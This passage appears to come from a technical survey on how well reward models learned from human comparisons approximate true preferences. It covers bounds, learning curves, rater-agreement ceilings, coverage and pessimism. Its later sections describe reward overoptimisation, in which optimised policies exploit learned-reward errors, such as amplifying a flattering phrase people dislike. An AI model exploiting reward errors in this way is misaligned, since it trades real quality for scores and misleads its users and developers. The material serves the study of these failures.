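Since scores run from 0 to 3, the width excludes nothing until it falls below 3, which takes about 2.5 trillion episodes. Until then, every trajectory has an optimistic reward of 3, so the agent cannot use it to choose between them. Elahi and colleagues instead used 10/√n, which falls below 3 after 12 episodes. They also compared several values in place of 10.

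Even 2.5 trillion is an underestimate. With seven features and trajectories of length at most 1, the relevant eigenvalue cannot exceed 0.071. B = 1 is also too small for a realistic rater, because under the paper's assumptions none of the four scores can then have a probability above 35%. At B = 2, the width is about 4,700 times larger.

Much of the excess comes from the step in the proof where Elahi and colleagues convert an error in the weights into an error in the expected score. They multiply by 2K exp(4B), which is 437 here, but differentiating the expected score shows that a factor of (K − 1)/(2√2) = 1.06 is enough. Changing only this factor would reduce the width to about 11,600/√n and the number of episodes from 2.5 trillion to 15 million.

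The experiments hardly test the confidence width, 10/√n. The width is the same for every trajectory, so adding it to the estimated rewards doesn't change their order. It affects the agent's choice only through the cap, which gives the best trajectories the same score. At 100 episodes, for example, the width is 1, so all trajectories with an estimated score above 2 are tied. The agent's success is therefore evidence that the estimated rewards were good enough to follow, but it doesn't show that 10/√n is a valid confidence width.

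### Rates and constants

The next table compares each theoretical limit with the simulation result, or with the value that replaced it. The last column shows how many times more data it would take for the theoretical limit to fall to the same level.

| Simulation | Theoretical limit | Actual error or width used | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, n = 500 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 17 times |
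| Pukdee and colleagues, n = 131,072 | at least 1.77 | at most 0.14 | at least 27,000 times |
| Elahi and colleagues, n = 6,000 | 62,000 | 0.13 | 230 billion times |

The first row gives the limit from the gradient argument and the error that, according to the large-sample calculation, 95% of samples stay below. The second row covers errors in score differences. Its limit uses the constants in the proof and omits the Rademacher term, which would only raise the limit. The third row uses the assumptions of the previous calculation, and its right-hand value is a width the experimenters chose, not a measured error.

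The limits differ so much mainly because they treat curvature differently. In the four-response problem, the proof assumes the lowest curvature that the length limit allows, 0.105, while the actual curvature on nearly every comparison is 0.249, which explains a factor of 2.4 out of four. Pukdee and colleagues' limit falls only like n^(−1/4), so doubling the constant means that 16 times as much data is needed to reach the same limit. Elahi and colleagues' width contains exp(4B) twice, which multiplies it by about 3,000 at B = 1 and nearly nine million at B = 2.

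The evidence on rates is weaker. Only the linear simulation supports n^(−1/2), and the Σ norm used there does not show that one weight never converges. The network simulation gives a slower rate, which may reflect its training, and the grid-world simulation did not measure the distance. A developer who keeps the 1/√n from a theorem but replaces its constant with a convenient number therefore no longer has a guarantee. Justifying the new number would require simulations of the actual learning procedure.

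## Accuracy on human comparisons as the number of labels grows

When people supply the labels, researchers usually report a reward model's accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons on which the model gives the higher reward to the response the person preferred. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A learning curve plots accuracy or loss against the number of training comparisons, n. In the best-known early curves, accuracy rises by about one percentage point each time n doubles.

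### Curves from 2020 to 2024

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters to judge summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. They used between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found nearly the same slope for crowdworkers' judgments of which chatbot response was more helpful. For a model with P parameters, they fitted

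accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(n/80,000).

If the logarithm is natural, doubling n adds 1.0 point of accuracy. For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the formula gives 68% at 8,000 comparisons and 71.5% at 80,000. Reaching 80% would take about 22 million comparisons. The formula can hold only over a limited range of n, since accuracy cannot grow logarithmically forever.

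It also fails for small n, at least in the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), where a 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels in place of people. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, learned models of every size had a loss hardly better than chance. Above that threshold, they all improved. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same ones four times did not.

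The slope also depends on the data. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared four public data sets and found the largest gains on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, at 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling. Larger models gained less from each doubling. On RewardBench, a standard benchmark whose comparisons come from other sources, more data often gave no improvement. A model trained on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF outperformed one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, the data set of Bai and colleagues.

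Shen and colleagues also flipped 30% of the training labels at random, and the models kept 79% to 95% of their original accuracy. Like the careless raters described earlier, the flips shrink the fitted reward differences without reversing them, and the predicted probabilities moved towards one half. Accuracy depends only on which reward is higher, so a learning curve can show high accuracy even when the sizes of the rewards are badly wrong.

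### Comparing the curves with 1/√n and 1/n

The proofs about distance suggest how quickly accuracy should approach its limit. Suppose the typical error in a reward difference is ε. The model then misorders mainly pairs whose true rewards differ by less than ε. The share of such pairs is roughly proportional to ε, and so is the accuracy lost on each, because raters are nearly evenly split on close pairs. Accuracy therefore falls short of its limit by an amount proportional to ε². This shortfall shrinks like 1/n if ε falls like n^(−1/2), as in the gradient argument, but only like 1/√n if ε falls like n^(−1/4), as in the argument from a uniform bound.

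The table shows several curves fitted to the total gain of 3.3 points that Stiennon and colleagues found as the number of comparisons grew from 8,000 to 64,000. The exponent −1/7 comes from an example in the deep network theory discussed earlier.

| Shape of the shortfall | 8,000 to 16,000 | 16,000 to 32,000 | 32,000 to 64,000 | Gain still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, accuracy grows like log n | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | unlimited |
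| n^(−1/7) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| 1/√n | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 1/n | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Within the measured range, the logarithm and the 1/√n curve are never more than 0.4 points apart. An accuracy near 70% measured on 10,000 test comparisons has a standard error of 0.46 points, so three doublings are too few to distinguish the two curves. But they give completely different results for the last column, which is roughly the gap between the fitted model and the true minimiser. Nobody observes the true minimiser, so the gap can only be extrapolated, and the estimate depends mostly on which curve the researcher assumed.

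Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied n over a wider range, from 600 to 300,000, using labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They used each learned reward to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to a prompt and recorded the highest average gain in the 70-billion-parameter model's reward. For their smallest learned model, a straight line in √(log n) explained 99.2% of the variation in this gain, and a line in log n explained 99.0%. Lines in √n and n explained only 80% and 57%.

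All four of these shapes grow without limit. Because the ten values of n were evenly spaced in √(log n), the close fit also limits how well a curve that levels off could match the data. A curve whose gap to its limit shrinks like 1/√n could explain at most about 94% of the variation, and one whose gap shrinks like 1/n at most about 77%. Growth was therefore slower and continued for longer than either rate predicts.

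This need not mean that the learned rewards improved slowly. The n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies only about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. This limit would apply even if the reward of every compared response were known exactly. In the simplest version of Aouad and colleagues' model, the limit rises from 3.8 standard deviations at 600 comparisons to 5.2 at 300,000.

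### Millions of comparisons

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They measured the loss on 12 test sets from other sources. On tests that required spotting deliberately flawed responses, the loss fell as a power of n. On tests with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, only the largest model improved consistently. On the three tests of subjective preference, the loss soon levelled off or rose at every model size.

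Wang and colleagues suspect that their models and the voters on Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena) differ over style. The models relied less on length as training went on, whereas the voters tend to favour long responses. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model looked better than the 7-billion one, but more forum data still did not help. ŵ approaches the w* of the forum's voters, which may differ from that of other people.

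Results on held-out forum pairs also suggest why average accuracy can rise so slowly. When the longer answer had won, the model was right 82% of the time very early in training and stayed near that level. When the shorter answer had won, accuracy started at 57% and then grew roughly like the logarithm of n.

The same team fine-tuned models on three smaller data sets and tested them on Chatbot Arena votes, again corrected for style. The last column is for a model trained on the forum pairs before this fine-tuning.

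| Comparisons | Data set | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion | 72 billion, after forum pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | HelpSteer2 | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| 100,000 | UltraFeedback | 63.2% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| 800,000 | RLHFlow | 66.2% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

The number of comparisons doubled almost seven times, from 7,000 to 800,000, and accuracy rose by about three points, or less than half a point per doubling. The three data sets also differ in who labelled them and how, so these figures don't isolate the effect of adding labels.

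Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, obtained much higher accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes, without the style correction. Their 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 26 million pairs selected from 40 million, reached 77.3%, compared with 64.2% for the best earlier open reward model they tested. In an experiment with an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unselected pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding selected pairs helped steadily. Training on about 290,000 selected pairs was enough to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

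People checked only a relatively small set of the 26 million pairs. Language models labelled similar pairs using that set as examples, and reward models filtered the rest. The human checking seems to have mattered most. In one round, selection by people raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 points for selection by language models alone.

Accuracy can also level off very early if the model has little left to learn. In *CDRRM*, a language model judges responses using written criteria for each prompt. *CDRRM* (2026) reports that the judge improved between 1,000 and 3,000 training samples and then stayed level up to 20,000.

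### The same number of labels from different sources

In the real-data experiment described earlier, Pukdee and colleagues held n at 10,000 and changed only the source of the training comparisons. (The errors are standard errors over five random seeds.)

| Training data | Accuracy | Connectivity | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 74.0% ± 0.3 | 0.00033 | 10.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.8% ± 0.5 | 0.00009 | 10.5 |
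| SHP (votes on Reddit) | 78.4% ± 0.2 | 0.00151 | 8.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 82.2% ± 0.1 | 0.00090 | 11.3 |

If accuracy rises by 1.1 points with each doubling of the labels, closing the 8.2-point gap between the worst and best sources would take about 170 times as many labels. The true number could be higher, because comparisons about safety may do little to improve accuracy on general instructions, however many are added.

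Pukdee and colleagues explain the order of the four data sets by connectivity and margin together. SHP covers the test pairs best, and UltraFeedback combines good coverage with the largest margins. This is plausible, but two quantities can explain almost any order of four data sets, and HH-RLHF ranks slightly below PKU-SafeRLHF despite doing better on both. A simpler explanation for UltraFeedback's lead is that its training pairs resemble the test pairs.

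The test labels came from Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, which disagrees with 23% of Chatbot Arena votes. The 82.2% therefore measures agreement with that model, and agreement with people could be quite different.

How much a given number of labels reveals also depends on how carefully people read. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) derives that, when raters' attention is low, the information in a label grows with the square of that attention. Raters who are half as attentive must therefore supply four times as many labels to provide the same information. If attention varies from question to question, the fitted Bradley–Terry model can reverse the true order.

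### Disagreement among labellers

Even a perfect reward model cannot match every label if raters disagree. Suppose a share p of raters prefers the first response. The best possible prediction then matches a randomly chosen rater's label with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Two raters chosen at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.8, the best accuracy is 80%, but two raters agree only 68% of the time.

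Agreement is therefore not the ceiling on accuracy, although papers often use it that way. If the average agreement over all pairs is α, the ceiling against a single rater's label lies between

α and (1 + √(2α − 1)) / 2.

The lower value applies if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper value applies if they split in the same proportion on every pair.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts label each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper calls a practical upper bound on accuracy. Its model reached 65.7%, and the paper attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. But the true upper bound could be anywhere from 71.4% to 83%. Four or more labels per pair could narrow this range, but three cannot, because the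 share of unanimous pairs and the agreement rate both depend only on the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that an expert prefers the first report in a pair.

*UrbanAlign* (2026) randomly splits the people who compared two street scenes into halves and measures how often the two majorities agree. For judgments of safety, they agreed 81.6% of the time. The paper's model reached 81.8%, and the paper suggests that this category is solved. The same formula puts the ceiling on accuracy between 82% and 90%.

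| Task | Human agreement | Possible ceiling | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles | 66.9% | 67% to 79% | 66.5% |
| Research reports | 71.4% | 71% to 83% | 65.7% |
| Safety of street scenes | 81.6% | 82% to 90% | 81.8% |

The first row comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who tested a model trained on Reddit posts. In every row, the data are consistent with either a model close to its accuracy limit or one that could still gain eight or more points.

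The measured ceiling also depends on how agreement is computed. In *TASTE* (2026), five raters compared each pair of graphic designs. The paper describes its ceiling of 74.1% as one rater's accuracy against the majority of the other four. However, its formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. Raters who flipped coins would score 69% by this formula. Leaving out the rater's own vote and counting ties as half would lower the 74.1% to between 55% and 65%.

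Agreement between different groups is even harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The reward model, which was trained on the crowdworkers' labels, agreed with them more often than the researchers did. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely, and the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

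### Error bars on a reported accuracy

Hoeffding's inequality applies to accuracy on held-out comparisons because the model was fixed before the test. Each comparison counts as 0 or 1, so R = 1. With m test comparisons and 95% confidence, the error bar is

± √(3.689 / (2m)),

or ±4.3 points for m = 1,000. (The normal approximation gives ±2.8 points for an accuracy near 70%.) An error bar of one point takes 18,400 comparisons.

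Detecting the effect of one more doubling of the training data is harder, because the difference between two models' scores on a comparison can be −1, 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality requires 61,000 test comparisons to detect a difference of 1.1 points. If the models disagree on 10% of the comparisons, the normal approximation requires about 3,200.

Many human test sets are far smaller. *DualEval* (2026) tests a proprietary and a public reward model on 120 to 376 human-labelled pairs in each of four domains, and concludes that the proprietary model is substantially closer to human preferences in all four. In the miscellaneous domain, the proprietary model scored 71.5% and the public one 65.5% on 200 pairs. Hoeffding's inequality gives an error bar of ±19 points on that six-point difference, and the normal approximation gives ±9 if the models err independently. Over all 891 pairs, the proprietary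 model leads by 13.4 points, with a Hoeffding error bar of ±9.1, so the data support the overall claim but not the claim about the miscellaneous domain.

A small test can still reveal a large fault. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model on 291 human comparisons of responses by assistants that remember facts about the user. The model scored 52.9% ± 8.0 points, which is consistent with guessing and with the 55.0% from always choosing the more popular type of response, but not with the 77.3% from Chatbot Arena. The model chose the response that drew on the memories 81.1% of the time, whereas people did so 45.0% of the time, a difference too large to be sampling error even with so few comparisons.

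These error bars assume independent test comparisons. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) removed 2,245 of its 24,806 held-out pairs because they shared a prompt with another part of the data. Only 121 shared a prompt with the training set, so that overlap could change the measured accuracy by at most half a point. The remaining 22,561 pairs cover 12,554 prompts. The error bar is ±0.9 points if the pairs are treated as independent, and ±1.2 if prompts are counted instead, as if each had the same number of pairs. Repeated raters can matter more. At one stage of Bai and colleagues' project, about 20 crowdworkers had supplied 80% of the data, so a random test split mostly measures how well the model predicts the same few people's choices.

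Reusing one benchmark to evaluate many models widens the error bars further. For 100 models fixed in advance, a union bound widens them from ±4.3 to ±6.4 percentage points. The wider bars are needed because the top score is partly luck. If all 100 models had a true accuracy of 70% and erred independently, the best would score about 73.6% on 1,000 comparisons.

In practice, developers change their models after seeing the scores. A score on 1,000 comparisons has 1,001 possible values, so ten rounds of feedback could lead a developer to any of 1,001¹⁰ different models. A union bound over all of them gives ±19 points. This is a worst case, in which the developer extracts as much information as possible from every score, and the actual bias is probably much smaller.

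Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and seven newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on the other benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. Developers may have fitted their models to the comparisons in RewardBench, or the newer benchmarks may test different abilities. Fresh comparisons collected in the same way as RewardBench's would distinguish these explanations, because scores should drop on them only if the first is correct.

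## What a small gap does not guarantee

The theorems so far bound how far ŵ is from w* on comparisons like those the developer collected. For the chatbot to give good responses, the rewards in w* must also reflect what people prefer, the comparisons must cover the responses the chatbot chooses between, and the chatbot's responses must stay similar to those in the comparisons while it trains on the learned reward. Any of these conditions can fail even when the excess loss is almost zero.

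### Preferences that no reward can represent

Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank three responses. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Every rater is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle.

Suppose also that raters rarely see A and C together. If each response has its own weight, the expected loss is lowest at rewards of 0.367 for A, 0 for B and −0.367 for C.

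| Pair | Share of comparisons | Raters who prefer the first | Prediction of w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 45% | 67% | 59% |
| B and C | 45% | 67% | 59% |
| A and C | 10% | 33% | 68% |

Most raters prefer C to A, but w* predicts the opposite. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions only brings ŵ closer to this wrong prediction. If A and B were the rare pair instead, w* would rank B first and A last, even though the raters' preferences were the same.

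The theorem of Pukdee and colleagues mentioned at the start explains why. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence that w* minimises weights each pair by how often raters compared it, so pairs that nobody compared do not count. In the example, the divergence is 0.245 for A and C but only 0.012 for each of the common pairs. The average is 0.035, lower than the 0.057 from giving all three responses the same reward. So w* depends on the choice of pairs as well as on the raters.

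Pukdee and colleagues also prove exactly when a reward exists that reproduces all the preference probabilities. For three responses, this requires the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A to multiply to 1. Here the product is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A developer with many labels for each of the three pairs could check this product, but in chatbot data hardly any pair occurs twice.

It is easier to find out how the pairs were produced. The Bradley–Terry model is exactly right if the data-generating process draws the preferred and rejected responses independently for each prompt. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may be wrong when the preferred response is an edited version of the rejected one.

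### Best-of-N data

When the winner and loser are drawn independently, the reward recovered by the loss is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of drawing a response as the winner divided by the probability of drawing it as the loser. This ratio depends on how the developer builds the data set. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work it out for a common procedure in which a language model writes N responses and an annotator picks the best as the winner.

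In the simplest version, the rejected response is a separate random draw from the same language model. If no single response is very likely, the learned reward is then approximately

(N − 1) · ln F,

plus a constant for each prompt, where F is the share of the model's responses that are worse. This reward ranks responses as the annotator does. But the annotator's own reward enters only through the ranking, so the sizes of the differences are a product of the procedure. With N = 4, the median response is 4.83 above the response at the 10th percentile, and the response at the 90th percentile is only 1.76 above the median. With N = 16, both differences are five times as large.

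The sizes matter because training maximises an average. Suppose the responses at the 10th, 50th and 99th percentiles have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10. A chatbot that gives the worst of these responses half the time and the best the other half has an average true reward of 5, while one that always gives the median response has an average of 1. The second chatbot nevertheless has the higher average learned reward for every N, because ln 0.5 = −0.69 is higher than the average of ln 0.1 and ln 0.99, which is −1.16. A reward that orders every pair of responses correctly can therefore still order two chatbots wrongly.

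In practice, developers usually take the rejected response from the same N candidates, so the better response always wins. As with unanimous raters, the loss then keeps falling as the rewards grow, so w* depends on how large the rewards are allowed to be. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, the result approaches that of the independent version as N grows.

The choice of N also affects what the comparisons cover. Reward differences grow in proportion to N, which makes pairs easier to rank. But more of the winners then come from the very top of the distribution, so raters see few comparisons between middling responses. In a simulation, a larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few comparisons, but with 131,072 comparisons N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. With real prompts from UltraFeedback, a larger N also helped in small samples, but it neither helped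 nor hurt in large ones.

### Comparisons that missed the important responses

Poor coverage can make the learned reward useless for choosing a response even if the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. The earlier four-response simulation illustrates a theorem of Zhu and colleagues. For every n above 1, a developer who picks the response with the highest learned reward loses at least 0.1 in true reward on average, even though ŵ converges to w* in the Σ norm.

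The loss arises when response 2 wins its only comparison with response 3, which makes the first weight positive in nearly every sample. One step in the published proof requires n above 500, but the result also holds for smaller samples. Once response 2 has won, the first weight can be negative only if response 1 wins more than 80% of its comparisons with response 2, but its true chance of winning each one is 52.5%.

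By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in the learned reward of a response with features φ is at most

‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ · √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ).

The second factor measures how poorly the comparisons cover the response. It is about 1 for response 4, the best one, but about √n for response 1, which cancels the improvement in the first factor.

### Pessimism

The remedy of Zhu and colleagues is to choose the policy (a rule for picking responses) with the highest worst-case average reward. Let f be a bound on ‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ. A policy's worst-case reward is the lowest average reward it gets under any allowed weight vector within f of ŵ. If φ now stands for the policy's average features, this is essentially the learned reward minus f · √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ).

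The proof is short. As long as w* lies within f of ŵ, no policy is worth less than its credit. The chosen policy is therefore worth at least its own credit, which is at least the credit of the best policy. That credit falls short of the best policy's true value by at most f · √(φ*ᵀΣ⁻¹φ*) for the error in the learned reward and the same again for the subtraction, where φ* denotes the best policy's average features. So

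loss in true reward ≤ 2f · √(φ*ᵀΣ⁻¹φ*).

The pessimistic choice requires good coverage only of the best policy. Picking the response with the highest learned reward requires good coverage of every response, because a single overrated response can be picked over a better one. The pessimistic bound also holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so if the data cover the best policy badly, the pessimistic choice still does nearly as well as the best well-covered policy.

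Since f is of order √(d/n)/γ, the bound on the loss shrinks at the rate 1/√n. With three features and 10,000 comparisons, f is 0.184. If the comparisons cover all three directions equally and φ* has length 1, the coverage factor is √3, and the loss is at most 0.64. With a million comparisons, it is at most 0.064.

Zhu and colleagues' lower bound on this loss grows with the coverage factor. If that factor can be as large as Λ, the bound is of order Λ√(d/n). In their construction, only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve the response whose value is in doubt, so doubling Λ quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

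There is no simple formula for the set of plausible rewards for neural networks, so developers have trained several reward models and lowered the reward where the models disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that outputs a distribution over rewards, and derives the lowered reward from that distribution. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO, like ordinary RLHF, treats the estimated reward as exact. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adds pessimism to DPO.

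Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model has a similar effect, because it keeps responses close to those in the data. This is plausible, but the penalty does not depend on Σ, so it penalizes a change equally whether the comparisons covered that direction thoroughly or missed it.

### How optimisation finds the errors

Suppose one in 1,000 of a language model's responses contains a flattering phrase that people dislike, but the reward model scores these responses above all others. They appear in about 0.2% of comparisons between two random responses. In the running example, they add at most 0.004 to the excess loss, far less than the 0.094 that the uniform bound allows with 10,000 comparisons.

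If the chatbot writes N responses and returns the one with the highest learned reward, users see the flattering phrase 1% of the time with N = 10, 63% of the time with N = 1,000, and almost always with N = 10,000. Reinforcement learning has the same effect more gradually, since it makes high-scoring responses more likely. The bound on the excess loss still holds, but it applies to an average over the original model's responses, and the responses users see now follow a different distribution.

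*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) cites a general theorem by Fluri and colleagues that when the distribution of responses shifts, a reward model with a small training error can lead to a policy that earns much less true reward than the best policy.

The best-known measurements come from 2022. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a "gold" reward model took the place of people, so the researchers could see the true reward while they optimised a learned one. The learned reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised and the original language model. The change in gold reward closely followed

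d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its data set. By the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from results for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. More comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. A language model five times larger reached its peak at almost the same divergence.

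The true reward falls only if the errors are especially large among the highest-scoring responses, as with the flattering phrase. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for the learned reward would always raise the true one. If the noise had a quarter of the true reward's variance, 80% of the apparent gain would be real, however hard the developer optimised.

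Leaving out the reward model does not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 to judge the responses. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted GPT-4's judgments with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, although a quadratic in d fitted them about as well as the formula did.

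A penalty on the divergence did not help much in the 2022 experiments either. The gold reward depended only on how far the language model had moved, so the penalty acted like stopping the training early. The divergence is in fact a weak limit on rare errors. Raising the probability of an event from p to q requires a divergence of only

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A policy with a divergence of 1 can raise the share of responses containing the flattering phrase from 0.1% to 22%. With a divergence of 5.9, the same as best-of-1,000 selection, the share can reach 90%.

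### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues point out that w* changes as the language model changes, because the expected loss is then averaged over different pairs. The three groups of raters showed how this can happen. If some allowed weight vector reproduced the true preferences exactly, it would minimise the loss for any mixture of pairs. If no allowed vector does, the best approximation for the original model's responses is generally not the best for the current model's.

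Their correction needs no new labels. It multiplies the loss on each old comparison by a weight. The weight is the probability that the current model would write both responses, divided by the probability that the original model would. The mean of the weighted loss is then the expected loss on the current model's responses. The developer refits the reward model with these weights, continues training the language model, and repeats.

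If no weight exceeds W, the excess loss on the current model's responses is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

4W · (Rademacher complexity) + W · C · √(2 ln(2/δ)/n),

where C is the largest possible loss. In the running example with 10,000 comparisons, this is W × (0.080 + 0.058) = 0.138W. It reaches 2, the largest excess loss possible, when W is about 15. Language models easily exceed that. If the current model makes every token in two 50-token responses 10% more likely, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. The bound also requires W² times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

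Ackermann and colleagues tested the unaltered weights on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a very small reward network. Ordinary training raised the true reward and then lowered it, while the corrected version came close to the optimum in three rounds. For language models, they flattened the weights, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of 13,800 into 1.01, so the theorem no longer applies.

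The flattened version still did well. The table shows how often a reward model used as the judge preferred the language model's response to a reference response.

| Task and language model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
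| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

It is less clear that the reweighting caused the improvement. The method also changes the penalty so that, after each round, it measures distance from the latest language model instead of the original. In a separate test with one random seed, ordinary training had a win rate of 59.6%, and changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Results in the main experiment varied by two or three points between seeds, so most of the gain may come from the penalty. The same reward model provided the labels and judged the results. In a further experiment, GPT-4.1 nano did both, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

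### Limits that restore a guarantee

If a new policy makes no response more than M times as likely as before, the bound on the average error increases by at most a factor of M. Best-of-N selection satisfies this condition with M = N, so a small N preserves much of the original guarantee.

How large N can safely be depends on what one measures. Sriraman and Block describe an earlier analysis by Huang and colleagues, who assumed a small mean squared error in the learned reward and measured the average true reward. In that setting, best-of-N selection is not optimal in general, and a variant that penalises unlikely responses does better. Sriraman and Block instead assume that the learned reward puts few pairs in the wrong order, and measure how often the chosen response beats a random one from the original model. By that measure, best-of-N selection with a well-chosen N is optimal.

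Their result compares best-of-N selection with some better policy and requires the original model to cover that policy, meaning that the policy should only rarely give responses that are far less likely under the original model than under the policy itself. Too large an N still leads to responses with a high learned reward but a low true reward. Sriraman and Block prove that a regularised variant avoids this decline in true reward at any N.

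Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study learning from labeled responses without assuming an accurate reward model. Every response is either good or bad, and the original model gives a good one with probability at least γ. For each training prompt, the learner sees k responses from that model, each labeled good or bad. It must then pick a good response from k new ones. If k is at least ln(1/ε)/γ, the new set contains a good response with probability at least 1 − ε. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, 47 responses are enough.

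Hanneke and colleagues prove that a finite number of training prompts is enough if and only if the class of rewards has a finite "alignment dimension". This dimension, which is similar to the VC dimension, is the largest number of response pairs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of one good and one bad response per pair. The guarantee still holds under optimisation because it concerns the response the learner picks, and the training and test responses come from the same unchanged model.

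Reinforcement learning changes the model. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) notes that guarantees for RLHF on a fixed data set depend on how well the data cover the target policy. The developer can restore coverage by collecting comparisons of the current model's responses, and the earlier bounds then apply to those responses. In the running example with three features, each such collection would need 34,000 new labels to limit the error in reward differences to 0.1.
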